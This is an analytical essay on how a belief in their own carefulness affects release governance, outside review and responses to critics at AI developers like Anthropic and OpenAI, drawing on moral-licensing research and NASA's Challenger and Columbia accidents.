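# How a safety-focused self-image affects governance and the response to criticism at AI developers

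## What a safety-focused developer is and who decides inside it

A safety-focused developer is a company that builds advanced AI and cited reducing AI risk as a reason for its founding. The term applies regardless of how the company behaved later. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, fit this definition, as does the much smaller Safe Superintelligence Inc. Google DeepMind fits it more loosely. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI sell similar systems but put less emphasis on caution when they describe themselves.

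All of these companies offer competing frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, except Safe Superintelligence, which set out to skip ordinary products. The risks range from AI helping cyberattackers and weapon makers to people losing control of systems more able than themselves. People who fear these outcomes may still choose to build the technology, usually arguing that somebody will build it anyway and that a careful company should be in the lead.

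This easily leads people to believe that their own company is more careful than its competitors. When leaders and staff share that belief, the company has a safety-focused self-image. A company can be more careful than its competitors without being careful enough, and people at two rival companies can both hold the belief although at most one group is right.

### Four foundings

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Their motto, "solve intelligence", did not mention danger, though Legg told an interviewer a year later that he ranked AI as the century's number one risk. Nobody held a clear lead in 2010, so the founders had no front-runner to distrust. Google bought the company in 2014, and with Google's money, DeepMind became the front-runner that others worried about.

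OpenAI came partly out of that worry. In an email of May 2015, which became public during their later court fight, Sam Altman suggested to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should get there first. The launch announcement that December described OpenAI as a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It did not mention getting there before Google or name any rival. The closest it came was to say that the world would need a leading institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

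Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because it felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control AI. Some also cited personal conflict between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

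In its first public announcement, Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" and reported raising $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Dario Amodei said the goal was research towards "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". Capability comes first in that list, and the company openly meant to make AI safer by building stronger AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 incorporation papers, which make it the company's legal purpose to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Later versions replace the phrase about improvement with "the long term benefit of humanity".

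Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its first research director, left in May 2024, months after taking part in a failed attempt to remove Altman as chief executive. A month later he announced Safe Superintelligence Inc., a company he had founded with two partners, as the Associated Press' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* reported. Superintelligence here means AI systems smarter than humans. On its website the company promised "one goal and one product" and work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It did not mention OpenAI, but the implied contrast was clear at the time. The founders also planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

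Distrust of the leader is therefore better documented for some of these foundings than for others. The evidence is testimony from several people for Anthropic, a private email for OpenAI, and little more than the sequence of events for Safe Superintelligence. There is none for DeepMind. None of the founders mentioned this distrust in their opening statement.

### Belief, statement and conduct

When people call a company "serious about safety", they may mean that its staff believe they are careful, that it tells the public it is careful, or that it acts with care. Any of these can easily be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

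People's beliefs show in what they say privately, what they say in interviews after they leave, and what they give up for those beliefs. Beliefs can also vary within one company, so what Anthropic's seven founders believed in 2021 is weak evidence of what its sales team believes in 2026. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and three former employees and two other people familiar with it told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

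Public statements are hard to interpret. In a celebratory speech at the Nasdaq exchange, hours before Anthropic's shares began trading, Daniela Amodei said the company differed from other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture. Anthropic was more reserved in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells them shares and that carries legal liability for misleading claims. The term "Company Purpose", meaning advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, appears 42 times in the prospectus's 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). But Anthropic added that it could not assure investors of achieving that purpose, and it listed "catastrophic or existential risks to society" among the possible results of badly handled AI.

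Readers drew opposite conclusions from this. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist found it remarkable how hard the company worked to warn investors that its work was dangerous. The blogger thezvi, who follows AI safety closely, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. Both may be fair readings. Lawyers write a prospectus for buyers of shares, so it is poor evidence of what anyone at the company privately thinks.

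OpenAI's founding statement shows the same difficulty on a small scale. In December 2015 the company wrote that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reposted the press release with that wording on the day of the announcement, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quotes it. On OpenAI's own website, as it stood in June 2026, the sentence ends at "as possible", with "safely" removed. Willison also traced how OpenAI edited the mission statement in its tax filings between 2016 and 2024. These edits are worth noticing, but they don't show whether OpenAI tested its models any less.

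A company's conduct is what it does, however anyone describes it, including which release it delayed, who could have stopped that release, and how much the delay cost. Staff can sincerely care about safety and still be careless, or be cynical about it and still behave well because customers or regulators insist. The critics' term "safetywashing" covers only companies that present themselves as safe for the sake of their reputation and do not act accordingly.

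### From training run to release

An AI developer's conduct consists largely of decisions about particular models. In its filings and policies, Anthropic names most of the people who make these decisions, so one of its models can serve as the example.

Research teams first choose a model's design and data, and senior managers give them the computer chips. In the first and most expensive phase, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. Choices made in this phase are hard to reverse because the company reserves the chips years ahead. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of them. Thezvi's own total for its commitments is nearer $800 billion. The company owes these payments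 whether or not a finished model goes on sale.

In post-training, researchers turn the raw text predictor into a usable assistant by rewarding the answers they want. Safety teams work alongside them, for instance on teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. Staff may start using the model for their own work at this stage, months before any customer sees it. This internal use matters for the company's rules because a model that helps write code inside the company can also do damage there.

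The developer then tests the model. A red team is a group that deliberately attacks a system to find its faults before others do. Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analyses which of the model's abilities could help cyberattackers (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). Testers compare such results with the company's safety framework, a written policy that links levels of capability to required safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. A capability threshold is a level of ability, named in the framework, that triggers stronger safeguards or a new review.

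The testers' findings contribute to a risk report, in which a developer assesses the dangers of its own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plan for development or release can go ahead. They may delay the model, restrict it to certain users or keep it from general use. The red team and the safety researchers only provide evidence and advice.

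Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence from testing and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. The board can reverse leadership's decision. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so Google's management and the board of its parent, Alphabet, have the final say on releases.

Anthropic's board is involved later and less often. Its safety and risk committee helps oversee the whole process, but the board must approve a risk report in only one case. This is when the company defends going ahead with a marginal risk argument, which holds that its model adds relatively little danger because other companies' systems pose the danger anyway. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic that can appoint part of its board, must then approve the report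 too. Sharma writes that the requirement applies when the decision relies "heavily" on the argument, while *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, uses "partly" for the February 2026 version. Under either wording, management drafts the reasoning that determines whether the board has to vote.

Outside reviewers come in at the end, if at all. In GovAI's account of version 3.0, an independent third party had to review the report only if the model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic judged that it had redacted a significant part of the published text. Anthropic gave up some of this control in April 2026. Since version 3.2, according to its change log, the trust may request an external review and must approve the choice of reviewers. The edition in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has separate sections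 on how the company selects reviewers and what access they get. Anthropic has also committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

Sharma, who sits on international AI standards committees and argues from the published documents, calls these safeguards substantive. But he says they leave open how management, the board and the trust settle a disagreement, and who checks that the required approvals came before the release. He also wants boards, before they approve a launch, to have the finance chief work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer contracts and pay, since a company that cannot afford a pause is unlikely to order one.

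The chief executive judges whether the safety evidence is adequate and is also responsible for the revenue that depends on that judgement. Because "adequate" has no fixed measure, a belief that the company is careful can influence this judgement. A chief executive who is sure that conscientious people ran the tests may accept evidence he would reject from a competitor, or he may hold his own staff to a stricter standard because he thinks that is the company's purpose.

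### The companies in late 2026

Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share and closed that day at $97.17. Including private placements, it raised more than $107 billion, the largest sum in any stock market debut, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Reports of its value differ depending on whether they count promised shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives about $1.3 trillion without them and $1.8 trillion with them. By 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. The seven founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters.

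Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's business took the same form in October 2025 and is controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI is reportedly considering a stock market listing in 2027 (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which, like Meta, has long been publicly traded.

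### Telling belief from competition

A safety-focused self-image might make a company's decisions more careful, by leading it to make sacrifices that its rivals refuse to make. It might make them less careful, by persuading leaders that they need fewer outside checks because their own intentions are good. Or it might have little effect, if companies in the same market do much the same things whatever they believe.

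Competition makes it hard to infer a developer's motives from its conduct. A company chasing a rival may cut its testing short, but so may a company convinced that its model is safe because careful people built it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", an idea it calls the race to the top. If that works, a careful release is also good business, so it is weak evidence of motive.

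Some comparisons can still separate the effects of a safety-focused self-image from those of commercial pressure. Meta and xAI face the same rivals and customers as Anthropic and OpenAI, so a lasting difference in how they respond to the same competitor's launch would suggest a cause other than the market. That cause might be the self-image or the sort of people a safety-focused company hires. Commercial pressure jumps when a rival releases a strong model or a company takes on shareholders, while a founding belief changes slowly. If a company loosens a rule within weeks of a rival's launch, competition is therefore the likelier cause.

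Other decisions have little effect on revenue, such as whether an outsider may read the full risk report, what a departing employee may say, and how the company answers a critic who has found a real mistake. If a safety-focused self-image weakens checks, the effect should be clearest in these decisions, because commercial pressure explains less of them. If it improves conduct, the effect should show where care costs the company money it will not get back, as in Sharma's example of a launch that slips past the end of the quarter after the company has promised customers delivery. Only about half a dozen companies can be compared, too few for statistics, so the test has to compare what one company did in a particular case with what a rival under the same pressure did at about the same time.

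## What research on other organisations says about belief in one's own virtue

Researchers have studied the effects of a favourable self-image at a transport agency, business schools, large companies and NASA. Much of this work concerns matters such as pay and rankings. It can show how a favourable self-image might weaken an organisation's checks and what that looks like from outside, but not how strong the effect is at any AI company.

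### Defending the organisation's good name

Organisational identity is what members believe is central, distinctive and lasting about their organisation. Members may think outsiders see it differently. People draw some of their self-respect from where they work, so they may take criticism of their employer as criticism of themselves.

Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich (1991) interviewed staff at the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs airports and bus terminals, about how the agency had dealt over several years with the growing number of homeless people sheltering in its buildings. Many saw the Port Authority as a professional body with technical skills and thought social work was not its job. Managers at first treated the problem as one for the police, and took it more seriously once bad press threatened the agency's reputation.

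Pride in the agency therefore kept managers from seeing homelessness as their problem at first, but later gave them a reason to act. A textbook from Oklahoma State University uses the case to raise the question of whether the Port Authority's public communication ever became "auto-communicative", meaning that it mostly served to persuade the agency's own members. The same could happen at a company that often tells the public how careful it is. The study is limited because it covers a single agency, relies largely on what staff recalled, and has no comparison group or measured effect.

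Kimberly Elsbach and Roderick Kramer (1996) studied business schools after *Business Week* published rankings that clashed with members' views of their schools. Members often responded by stressing qualities the ranking had left out, or by comparing their school with a different group of schools. This let them keep their good opinion of the school without proving the ranking wrong.

Staff at a safety-focused developer can respond to outside criticism in the same way, by saying that the company's competitors are worse. That is a fair answer to a critic who ranked the company below its competitors, but it doesn't address the criticism that the company's tests were too weak to detect a danger.

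### Moral licensing

Moral licensing is the finding that people who have just acted well, or affirmed their own virtue, allow themselves to behave worse afterwards. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller ran the best-known experiments on it in 2001. According to Castilla and Benard's summary in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (2010), people who had the chance to disagree with sexist statements were then more likely to recommend a man over a woman in a made-up hiring case.

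The usual explanation is that disagreeing with the statements gave people "moral credentials". Most of us don't want to look prejudiced, even to ourselves, so we check decisions that might look that way. Someone who has just shown that she isn't sexist has less reason to check, so she sees her preference for the male candidate as an ordinary judgement about two applicants.

Moral licensing should matter most where the right decision is unclear, such as when a model's test results are borderline and the person in charge can read them either way. The theory isn't needed to predict that a company will avoid releasing a model that has obviously failed its tests.

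Researchers still dispute how large the effect is. Some pooled the published experiments and found a modest average effect, but others argued that journals' preference for positive results had inflated it, and some attempts to repeat well-known licensing experiments found little or no effect. The experiments also measure what people do within minutes of a small good deed, whereas a founding belief lasts for years and people build careers on it. Licensing is a plausible mechanism for a safety-focused company, but the laboratory evidence is too weak to support the argument on its own.

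### Companies that call themselves fair

Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard tested something closer to a company's self-image. Castilla had already studied a large service company that paid merit bonuses. Women, ethnic minorities and immigrants there got smaller rewards than white men with the same job, supervisor and performance score (MIT Sloan, *What is a meritocracy paradox?*). But he only had data from after the company introduced its merit system, so he couldn't tell whether the gap persisted despite the system or because of it.

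The two researchers therefore ran three experiments with 445 people, most of them business students with several years of work experience. Participants played a manager at an invented company and read its five core values. Half read values that stressed merit, such as "raises and bonuses are based entirely on the performance of the employee", and half read neutral values about how evaluations worked. Participants ticked the values they agreed with, then divided $1,000 in bonuses among three employees, including a man and a woman with equally good reviews. The researchers swapped the man's and woman's reviews so that the wording couldn't explain any difference.

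| Experiment | Participants | Bonus gap, merit values | Bonus gap, comparison values | Chance of so large a difference between the groups if the values had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | Men $46 ahead | Women $51 ahead | Below 0.1% |
| 2 (third employee a woman) | 115 | Men $34 ahead | Women $47 ahead | 0.1% |
| 3 (new comparison values) | 101 | Men $46 ahead | Women $2 ahead | 16% |

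In the first experiment, the man's bonus under the merit values was about 12% larger than the woman's. Male and female participants both showed the effect, even though they did not strongly believe the company was meritocratic. The merit values raised their rating of how meritocratic the company was only from 3.57 to 4.05 on a seven-point scale.

The last row of the table is a problem, though, because in the first two experiments more than half of the difference between the groups came from the comparison group, whose members favoured the woman. Castilla and Benard suspected that their own wording had caused this. The original comparison values left bonuses to the manager's discretion, which may have made participants suspect that earlier reviewers had been unfair to women and try to make up for it. The third experiment removed that wording, which makes it the cleanest test of the three,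 and its comparison group treated the man and the woman almost equally. The merit group still favoured the man by $46, as predicted, but with only 101 participants the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

If Castilla and Benard are right, the suspicious participants corrected for the bias they expected, while those who had just endorsed a fair company made no such correction. The researchers call this evidence indirect because no experiment directly compared values that mentioned discretion with values that didn't.

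Bias also varied with how visible the decision was. It was clearest in bonuses, which colleagues rarely see, and weaker in ratings for hiring, promotion and dismissal, decisions that everybody notices. Castilla and Benard had expected this because earlier research suggests people are more biased when they don't expect anyone to examine their judgement.

Castilla and Benard did not test why the effect occurs. Moral credentials are one possible explanation. Another is that people who feel objective trust their own opinions more, including their prejudices, and act on them more readily. Under either explanation, Castilla and Benard would not expect the effect in managers who had no bias. By analogy, a safety-focused self-image would make a company's leaders less wary of a reason they already had to rush out a model, such as a competitor's launch, rather than give them a new reason.

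The experiments are still a long way from an AI company. The employer was fictional and the stakes were small.

Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong (2013) looked for moral licensing in large US companies. They found that companies with more socially responsible conduct tended to have more irresponsible conduct later, especially where the chief executive cared about appearing moral. The study was observational, so the pattern could have other causes. For example, executives who foresee a scandal might spend on good works beforehand, and outsiders may look harder for misconduct at a company that advertises its virtue.

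### NASA as a "perfect place"

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing its seven crew members. The physical cause was a piece of insulating foam that came off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and damaged the left wing. During re-entry, superheated air entered the damaged wing and melted its aluminium structure from inside.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam" (*Why The Accident Occurred*, the second part of its *Report Volume I*, 2003). The board had decided early on that the accident probably had roots in NASA's history and culture. It spent nearly seven months investigating, examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews.

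The board traced that culture to the Apollo programme. Praise for the 1969 moon landing strengthened the staff's faith in their own way of working and created an image of NASA as a "perfect place". The board took this phrase from an earlier scholar, along with his description of it as "the best organization that human beings could create to accomplish selected goals". The board agreed that NASA had been very successful during Apollo, but thought the harm came from keeping the image afterwards, when money was short and the job had changed from exploring space to flying the same vehicle repeatedly.

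NASA's image of itself had already done damage by January 1986, when the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, wrote that managers may have forgotten the shuttle was still experimental, partly because of "their own well-nurtured image of the program". After Challenger, managers tried to preserve the belief that NASA was a perfect place and that nobody else could run human space flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that they "lost their ability to accept criticism" and rejected the advice of many outside panels, including the Rogers Commission. Quoting an expert on organisations, the board wrote that outside doubt strengthened their will to "impose the party line vision on the environment, not to reconsider it".

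The board's own account shows that NASA made many of the changes the Rogers Commission had recommended, so "rejected" is too simple a description. NASA moved control of the shuttle programme to headquarters and opened a new safety office there. But it did not give that office the direct authority over safety that the commission had asked for, and each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. An outsider could have seen the reform on an organisation chart without learning that the new office lacked this authority, unless he asked who could stop a launch.

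The board's passage on the "perfect place" is about criticism from outside, but engineers inside NASA and at its contractors faced related obstacles. Before Challenger, the seals had repeatedly behaved in ways that their design did not allow, and managers came to treat this as an acceptable risk. They went ahead with a launch in very cold weather "despite the concerns of their engineers", in the words of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA had made a contractor show that the launch would be unsafe. Normally, those who want to launch have to prove that it is safe. Under the reversed rule, engineers who are worried but have incomplete data are overruled, because they can't prove that a launch is unsafe.

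Foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in 2003. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights, and they had returned. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who were worried about the strike asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The accident investigation board wrote of "many missing signals" that might have changed managers' view of the risk in both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, as quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* on Space.com. The Center for Public Integrity, a US investigative news organisation, lists among the board's findings a culture that stifled professional differences of opinion.

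Past success made the managers' confidence look reasonable. In September 2001 a senior NASA official, William Readdy, testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. He called the record "a testament to the quality and dedication" of its managers and workforce. By then the shuttle had flown for 13 years without a loss since returning to service after the Challenger accident. It completed 87 missions between that return and the Columbia accident.

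The shuttle's 87 safe flights in a row couldn't show that careful people had made it much safer than a vehicle that kills its crew once in every hundred flights. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, reported estimates that 97 to 99 percent of shuttle flights would succeed. At 99 percent, the chance of 87 successes in a row is about 42 percent, and at 98 percent it is still about 17 percent. An outside committee warned in 1990 that NASA would probably lose another shuttle within several years, and complained that NASA did not respond enough to valid criticism.

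Lack of money also explains much of what happened. The shuttle programme's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, and its workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. Managers were under pressure to deliver a part of the International Space Station by a fixed date. Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA for most of that time, also favoured a management theory that treated checks and balances as unnecessary and sometimes harmful. Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, named "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances" as the organisational cause, according to Warwick, a journalist at *Flight International*. Budget cuts, Goldin's theory and the belief in a perfect place could each have produced that loss. The Los Angeles Times (2003) gave a similar mixture of causes, from NASA's "can do" attitude to careless cost-cutting.

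The board could not separate these causes, and it was working in hindsight, which makes warnings look clearer than they were. Some proud agencies may also have had no accident and so no board of inquiry. The best evidence that the self-image was a separate cause is how NASA treated outside advice. A tight budget can explain why managers postponed an expensive repair, but not why they were so sure that outsiders had nothing to teach them.

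NASA staff believed above all in their competence, while people at a safety-focused developer may believe in both their competence and their good motives. Both beliefs could lead them to trust their own judgement too much.

### Safety culture and the habit of expecting failure

Safety culture means the shared habits and assumptions that shape how people in an organisation deal with danger, such as whether they report mistakes and whether a junior engineer can stop the work. It differs from a belief that the organisation is safe. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia called NASA's safety culture broken, although many people there cared deeply about astronauts' lives.

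Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply research on past disasters to AI. They argue that safety depends on the entire arrangement of people, incentives and equipment, and that a system can fail even when each part works as its designers intended. Their warning signs include cultures of "no bad news", constant rush and weak internal controls. They also reject the idea, held by many founders of safety-focused companies, that AI could itself be a disaster, but their warning signs don't depend on who is right about that.

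Kroll and colleagues give an example involving well-meaning developers. A healthcare model meant to find the patients who most needed extra care used past spending on each patient to measure how ill they were. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same illness, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. They say the developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it. The developers' good intentions led them to look for bias, but outsiders had to find it.

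Research on high-reliability organisations supports a more hopeful view. These are groups that do dangerous work for long periods with few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers. Members are often very proud of their record, but much of their pride lies in expecting things to go wrong. They treat a small fault as a possible sign of a larger one and reward people for reporting it. They also worry that a long run without accidents will make them careless.

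The Columbia board used a similar standard. It consulted experts on nuclear submarines, nuclear power plants and other dangerous but apparently reliable operations, and found that the shuttle programme fell short of them. It also recommended an independent engineering authority and wrote that it had "no confidence" in the shuttle's long-term safety if NASA relied only on being more vigilant after the accident. The board expected NASA's staff to be more careful for a while, but it wanted protection that would still work once they became less careful.

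Kroll and colleagues want organisations to give safety staff senior posts and to accept "curmudgeons", whom they define as pathologically critical thinkers. This is hard to do in a company where everyone is proud of the mission, but it may be easier if they are also proud of finding fault.

This research has weaknesses too. Researchers chose these groups for their good records, so nobody knows how many organisations with the same habits had accidents anyway. Also, Navy crews and air traffic controllers don't lose customers to a competitor when they delay a flight.

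A public promise to accept certain limits may bind a company, because its leaders lose credibility with recruits, customers and legislators if they break it. People hired because of the promise may object or leave, and journalists can quote the old wording. Psychologists have also found that people who state a position publicly are less willing to abandon it. A promise binds best when outsiders can tell whether the company has kept it. For example, a journalist could prove that a company broke a promise to stop training at a named point, but could not prove that it broke a statement like "We take safety seriously".

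### What to look for at AI developers

If a safety-focused self-image weakens checks, a company that has one can be expected to scrutinise itself less than its rivals scrutinise themselves. Its staff would accept test results for their own model that they would call inadequate from a competitor. Objectors would have to prove that a model was dangerous before anyone delayed it. Outsiders would get less access than at companies that make no special claim to be careful.

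If a safety-focused self-image were affecting a company's governance, its leaders would also relax rules for moral reasons. Any company may drop a rule that costs too much, but self-image is the likelier cause when leaders argue that their company is too important to a good outcome for the world to be held back, and would not accept the same argument from a competitor.

Management would thank and consult employees who disagree, and perhaps give them a committee, but would not give them the power to stop anything. This is roughly what happened to the safety office NASA opened after Challenger. In a harsher version, colleagues would treat the objection as disloyalty to the mission. In both cases the company would keep its record of listening to dissent without changing its decisions.

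If outsiders criticised the company, its leaders would discuss the critics' motives more than their claims. They might say the critics work for a competitor, want attention or don't understand the technology. This is sometimes true and sometimes relevant. But critics with bad motives may still have found a real mistake, so the test is whether the company also answers their claims.

If a company's safety-focused self-image constrains its behaviour, the company should accept restraint that puts it at a disadvantage, such as delaying a release and letting a competitor get ahead. It should disclose problems before a journalist or regulator forces it to. When somebody shows that it was wrong, it should change the practice in question, not just add a paragraph to its website, and preferably let an outsider check the change.

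These predictions can come true at the same company. Castilla and Benard found more bias in decisions that few people see, so a company might handle a famous release very well but the contracts of departing staff poorly. The number of problems a company discloses is also hard to interpret, because a more careful company looks harder and will find more. It is more useful to know who found each problem, how long the company waited before announcing it, and what it changed.

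### Other explanations for the same conduct

Commercial competition can produce nearly everything on the first list without anybody feeling virtuous. Kroll and colleagues say that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem on its 737 MAX 8 airliner, which later had fatal accidents. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had worked well in an existing military aircraft, although there were important differences that pilots weren't told about.

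Competition and self-image can also work together. A rival's launch gives managers a reason to hurry, and their belief that they are careful people keeps them from noticing how much the launch affects them. In that case a rule would change soon after the launch, as it would under competition alone, but managers would defend the change as good for safety and sincerely believe it. Private messages and testimony could reveal that belief, which the timing of the change would not show.

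Safetywashing is another possibility. Castilla and Benard cite a long line of research on organisations that adopt procedures mainly as rituals to look legitimate, whether or not the procedures work. Safetywashing differs from licensing in what the leaders believe. Leaders who are safetywashing know that the procedure does little, or don't care, whereas leaders with an inflated self-image think it works. The two can look identical from outside. Private documents in which leaders mock a safety rule they praise in public point to safetywashing. If leaders praise the rule just as warmly in private and never check whether it works, an inflated self-image is more likely.

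Safetywashing is also harder to prove than false claims about pollution. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions, but experts disagree about which methods would make an advanced AI system safe. A company can therefore choose the method that suits it and sincerely call that safety, and a critic can accuse it of safetywashing merely because she prefers a different method.

When a company loosens its safety rules, critics are most likely to overlook the possibility that its leaders have honestly changed their minds. Companies wrote their first safety rules before they had much experience with the models the rules covered, so some were bound to be wrong. Removing a useless rule can make a company safer if its staff then spend their time on something better. Leaders who have honestly changed their minds should be able to say what they learned and when. They should sometimes tighten rules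 in response to new evidence as well as loosen them, and they should not mind if a competitor uses the same argument. Announcing the change before they need it also counts in their favour, because dropping a rule in the week it would have delayed a release invites suspicion even when the reasons are good.

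## The argument that the most careful developer must stay ahead

Leaders who believe the world is safer with their company in the lead can relax a rule for moral reasons. Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued in writing for something like this belief. Anyone who accepts it counts a lost lead as harm to the public as well as to shareholders.

One argument that the most careful developer must stay ahead is that competitors copy a leading company's good practices. Another is that a careful company in front keeps a careless one from building the most dangerous systems first. Many people hold both views, but only the second depends on a low opinion of whoever would lead instead.

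### Amodei's race to the top

Dario Amodei makes the influence argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November 2026. He writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. A company that built AI carefully could therefore lower the risk from everyone's models. Other companies could adopt the safety techniques it published, and would match its good practices to compete for the best recruits. Its public analyses of risk would also help society oversee the industry.

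Amodei's most concrete evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he writes that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down what that practice was. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies become much more interested in it once a few candidates have told them. He names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders can't check this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, likes the idea but points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to seem a good cultural fit may cite a practice they care little about.

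Public evidence is better in the case of embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to admitting them in September 2026, before any law required it, and OpenAI then did the same. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment from both companies but adds that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised.

Amodei says the race to the top "does not mean rushing to build safe AI faster than ...". The idea he rules out is close to the displacement argument, but he does use that argument about governments. He opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

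He also admits that the race to the top involves "a real tension". A leading company can pull the others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

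Mowshowitz takes the admission to mean that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and drawing competitors into both. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers the best current practices "woefully inadequate". Someone who thought those practices were nearly good enough could reasonably accept the trade.

### OpenAI's Charter

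OpenAI's founders had earlier made the displacement argument, in the May 2015 email in which Altman hoped someone other than Google would develop AI first. OpenAI added the influence argument in April 2018, while Amodei was working there, in its Charter, a short statement of principles. It wrote that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AI changed society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

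OpenAI also promised in the Charter that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of the race to AGI would leave no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

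OpenAI promised to help a safety-conscious competitor win, which few companies would do. But it kept the right to judge which competitors qualified, and left the terms to case-by-case agreements. People who think their own company is the most careful will seldom find a competitor that qualifies. In late 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for the industry to slow down, but the two companies were still competing.

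Amodei similarly promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This also leaves the judgement to the company. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he expects to notice if he is wrong.

OpenAI has continued to describe itself as the careful developer. When nine current and former employees accused the company in June 2024 of putting profit and growth first, a spokesperson replied that OpenAI was proud of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). By November 2026 the company was also giving a reason for competing that doesn't depend on being safer than its rivals. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent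 a concentration of power".

### Zarkesh's objection

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training Claude to operate computers, and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. He left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He dated the letter 26 November and updated it on 1 December, the day after Amodei published his essay.

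Zarkesh thinks the founders sincerely believed that the world would be better off if the people developing AGI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He is also confident that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But he worries that people who think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have "a strong altruistic case" for keeping it ahead, which makes it easier for them to compromise on safety principles to keep it there. He was disturbed by how much it took to justify any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind.

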